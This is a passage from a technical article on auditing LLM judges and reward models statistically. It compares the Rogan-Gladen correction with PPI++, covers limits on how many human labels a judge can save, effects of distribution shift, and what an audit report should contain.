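[v(1 − v)/n + (1 − b)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + b² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

for n judged responses and human labels on m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect ones. Suppose b is 0.5, the auditor has 100 labels of each kind, and the judge's verdicts are unlimited. The standard error is 2.7 percentage points if both rates are 0.9, and 17 points if both are 0.6. Ignoring the judge and simply averaging 200 human labels gives 3.5 points, so the weaker judge makes the estimate far worse.

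In this balanced case, the correction beats human labels alone only if both rates are above about 0.85, the point above which resolution exceeds half the uncertainty term. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the corresponding condition, although Claude-Opus-4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

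### How many human labels a judge can save

A different estimator avoids most of this loss. Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge to check whether the labelled sample is typical:

estimate = average human label + λ × (judge's average on the other responses − judge's average on the labelled ones)

Suppose people find 56 percent of a labelled sample correct, and the judge accepts 62 percent of that sample but 58 percent of the other responses. The sample was probably a little easier than the rest, so with λ = 0.6 the estimate falls by 0.6 times the 4-point difference, to 53.6 percent. The tuned version, PPI++, chooses λ to minimise the variance of the estimate. If the judge is uninformative, λ is close to zero and the estimate is close to the human average.

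*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the Rogan-Gladen correction with PPI++. In simulations with both rates at 0.6, the correction's intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++. On real Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, 90 percent intervals for a model's win rate had average widths of 0.76 to 0.96 with the correction and 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++. The correction's intervals are nearly useless, because a win rate can only lie between 0 and 1. The PPI++ intervals are slightly wider than the roughly 0.25 that the human labels used in each estimate, about 41 to 49 of them, would give on their own, so the judges seem to have saved no labels.

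This is close to what theory predicts for weak judges. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can stretch the human labels by a factor of more than 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the truth. The result assumes a yes-or-no verdict and randomly chosen labels. For such a verdict, ρ² is RES/UNC, so the limit is

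UNC/(UNC − RES)

Unlimited verdicts can remove only the variance that the judge explains, which is RES, and reducing the rest requires more human labels. The table shows both effects when half the responses are correct.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Resolution | Multiplier for the judge's sampling variance | Limit on stretching human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 25 | 1.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.04 | 6.25 | 1.19 |
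| 0.8 | 0.09 | 2.8 | 1.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

With a judge in the third row, 100 human labels can give an estimate at most as precise as 156 human labels would give alone. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. When the two classes are equally common and the judge is equally accurate on both, these thresholds correspond to accuracies of about 82 and 72 percent.

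High agreement with people does not guarantee any saving. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the truth 90 percent of the time and saves nothing. A better judge with the same agreement might catch every wrong response but reject an equal number of correct ones. Its resolution is 0.04 out of a possible 0.09, which gives a saving factor of 1.8. Dorner and colleagues proved that this factor can't exceed two if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model it evaluates. On two benchmarks, they found factors above two only when strong judges evaluated much weaker models.

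There are ways around this limit. Checking an answer may be much easier than producing it, so a judge can be more accurate than the model it evaluates. Graded scores carry more information than bare verdicts, and using them increased the savings in those experiments, though not above a factor of two for the strongest models. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends collecting more human ratings for the types of response where the judge predicts those ratings poorly.

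### When the labels come from another model's responses

PPI++ also has a weakness, which Lee and colleagues point out, because it assumes that the labelled responses are typical of those under evaluation. Suppose the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 is used on a new model that is right 80 percent of the time, but the labels come from an old model that was right 50 percent of the time. The judge accepts 60 percent of the old model's responses and 78 percent of the new model's. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives (0.78 − 0.30)/0.60, which is the correct 80 percent. PPI++ gives only 61 percent if λ is kept at 0.625, the best value for the old model.

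The correction works here because the judge's two rates stayed the same. That assumption can also fail, since a better model may make subtler mistakes. If specificity on the new model's responses falls to 0.5, the judge accepts 82 percent of them and the corrected estimate is 87 percent. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* partly accounts for this by letting a judge's error rates differ between kinds of response. A safer solution is to label a random sample of the new model's responses and use PPI++.

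Without correction, a comparison of two models can be badly misleading. Suppose two models are both right 80 percent of the time, but the judge accepts 3 percentage points more of one model's responses because they are longer. With 5,000 responses from each model, that difference is almost four standard errors, so one model will appear significantly better. In simulations by Arawjo, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of such false findings was highest when agreement between the judge and people was "almost perfect".

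### Acting on the two measurements

The table gives the usual response to each combination of calibration error and resolution.

| | Low resolution | High resolution |
|---|---|---|
| **Low calibration error** | Use the scores only for averages over the same mix of cases. Look for lost evidence before using them to select, filter or train. | Use the scores as probabilities and set thresholds directly. |
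| **High calibration error** | Rework or replace the judge. Recalibration will only move its scores towards the base rate. | Recalibrate on separate labels. If frequencies rise steadily with the score, its order is already usable. |

No single cutoff separates high calibration error or resolution from low. If calibration error exceeds resolution, treating the scores as probabilities gives a worse Brier score than always predicting the base rate. Resolution should be clearly above what chance would produce, and dividing it by the uncertainty term gives the share of the variation in outcomes that the score explains. A share of 0.36 may be plenty for sorting responses into a review queue but too low to save many human labels.

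The same judge can belong in different cells for different uses, because its resolution may be high for the outcome event but low for the correctness event, or high across prompts but low within a single prompt.

### What to report and when to repeat the audit

An audit report should let a reader repeat the calculation and see which uses it supports. At a minimum, it should contain:

- the event that the score forecasts, the judge or reward model's version, and the full prompt, including any examples
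- where the responses and labels came from, how many prompts they cover, and an estimate of the label error
- the base rate, calibration error, resolution and AUC, with intervals that allow for shared prompts
- the binning and bias correction, with the number of cases and the observed frequency at each score
- the same measures after recalibration, on labels that played no part in fitting it
- a test of the intended use, such as coverage at the chosen error limit, the quality of best-of-N winners, or sensitivity and specificity

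A change to the judge or its prompt requires a new audit, but the auditor can often reuse the existing labels by rerunning the judge on the same responses. Even small changes can matter. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied only the balance of "yes" and "no" verdicts among the examples in a judge's prompt. A skew towards "yes" inflated the measured accuracy on the NExT-QA benchmark by 26.8 points, while an equal skew towards "no" left the judge close to the human consensus.

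New labels are necessary when the responses change, whether because a different model writes them, further training has changed the old one, or users have started asking harder questions. Between audits, a company can watch the distribution of scores without new labels. A sudden shift is a good reason to collect labels early. A stable distribution is weaker evidence that they can wait, because a judge that gives 0.9 to sound answers can also give 0.9 to a new kind of wrong answer.
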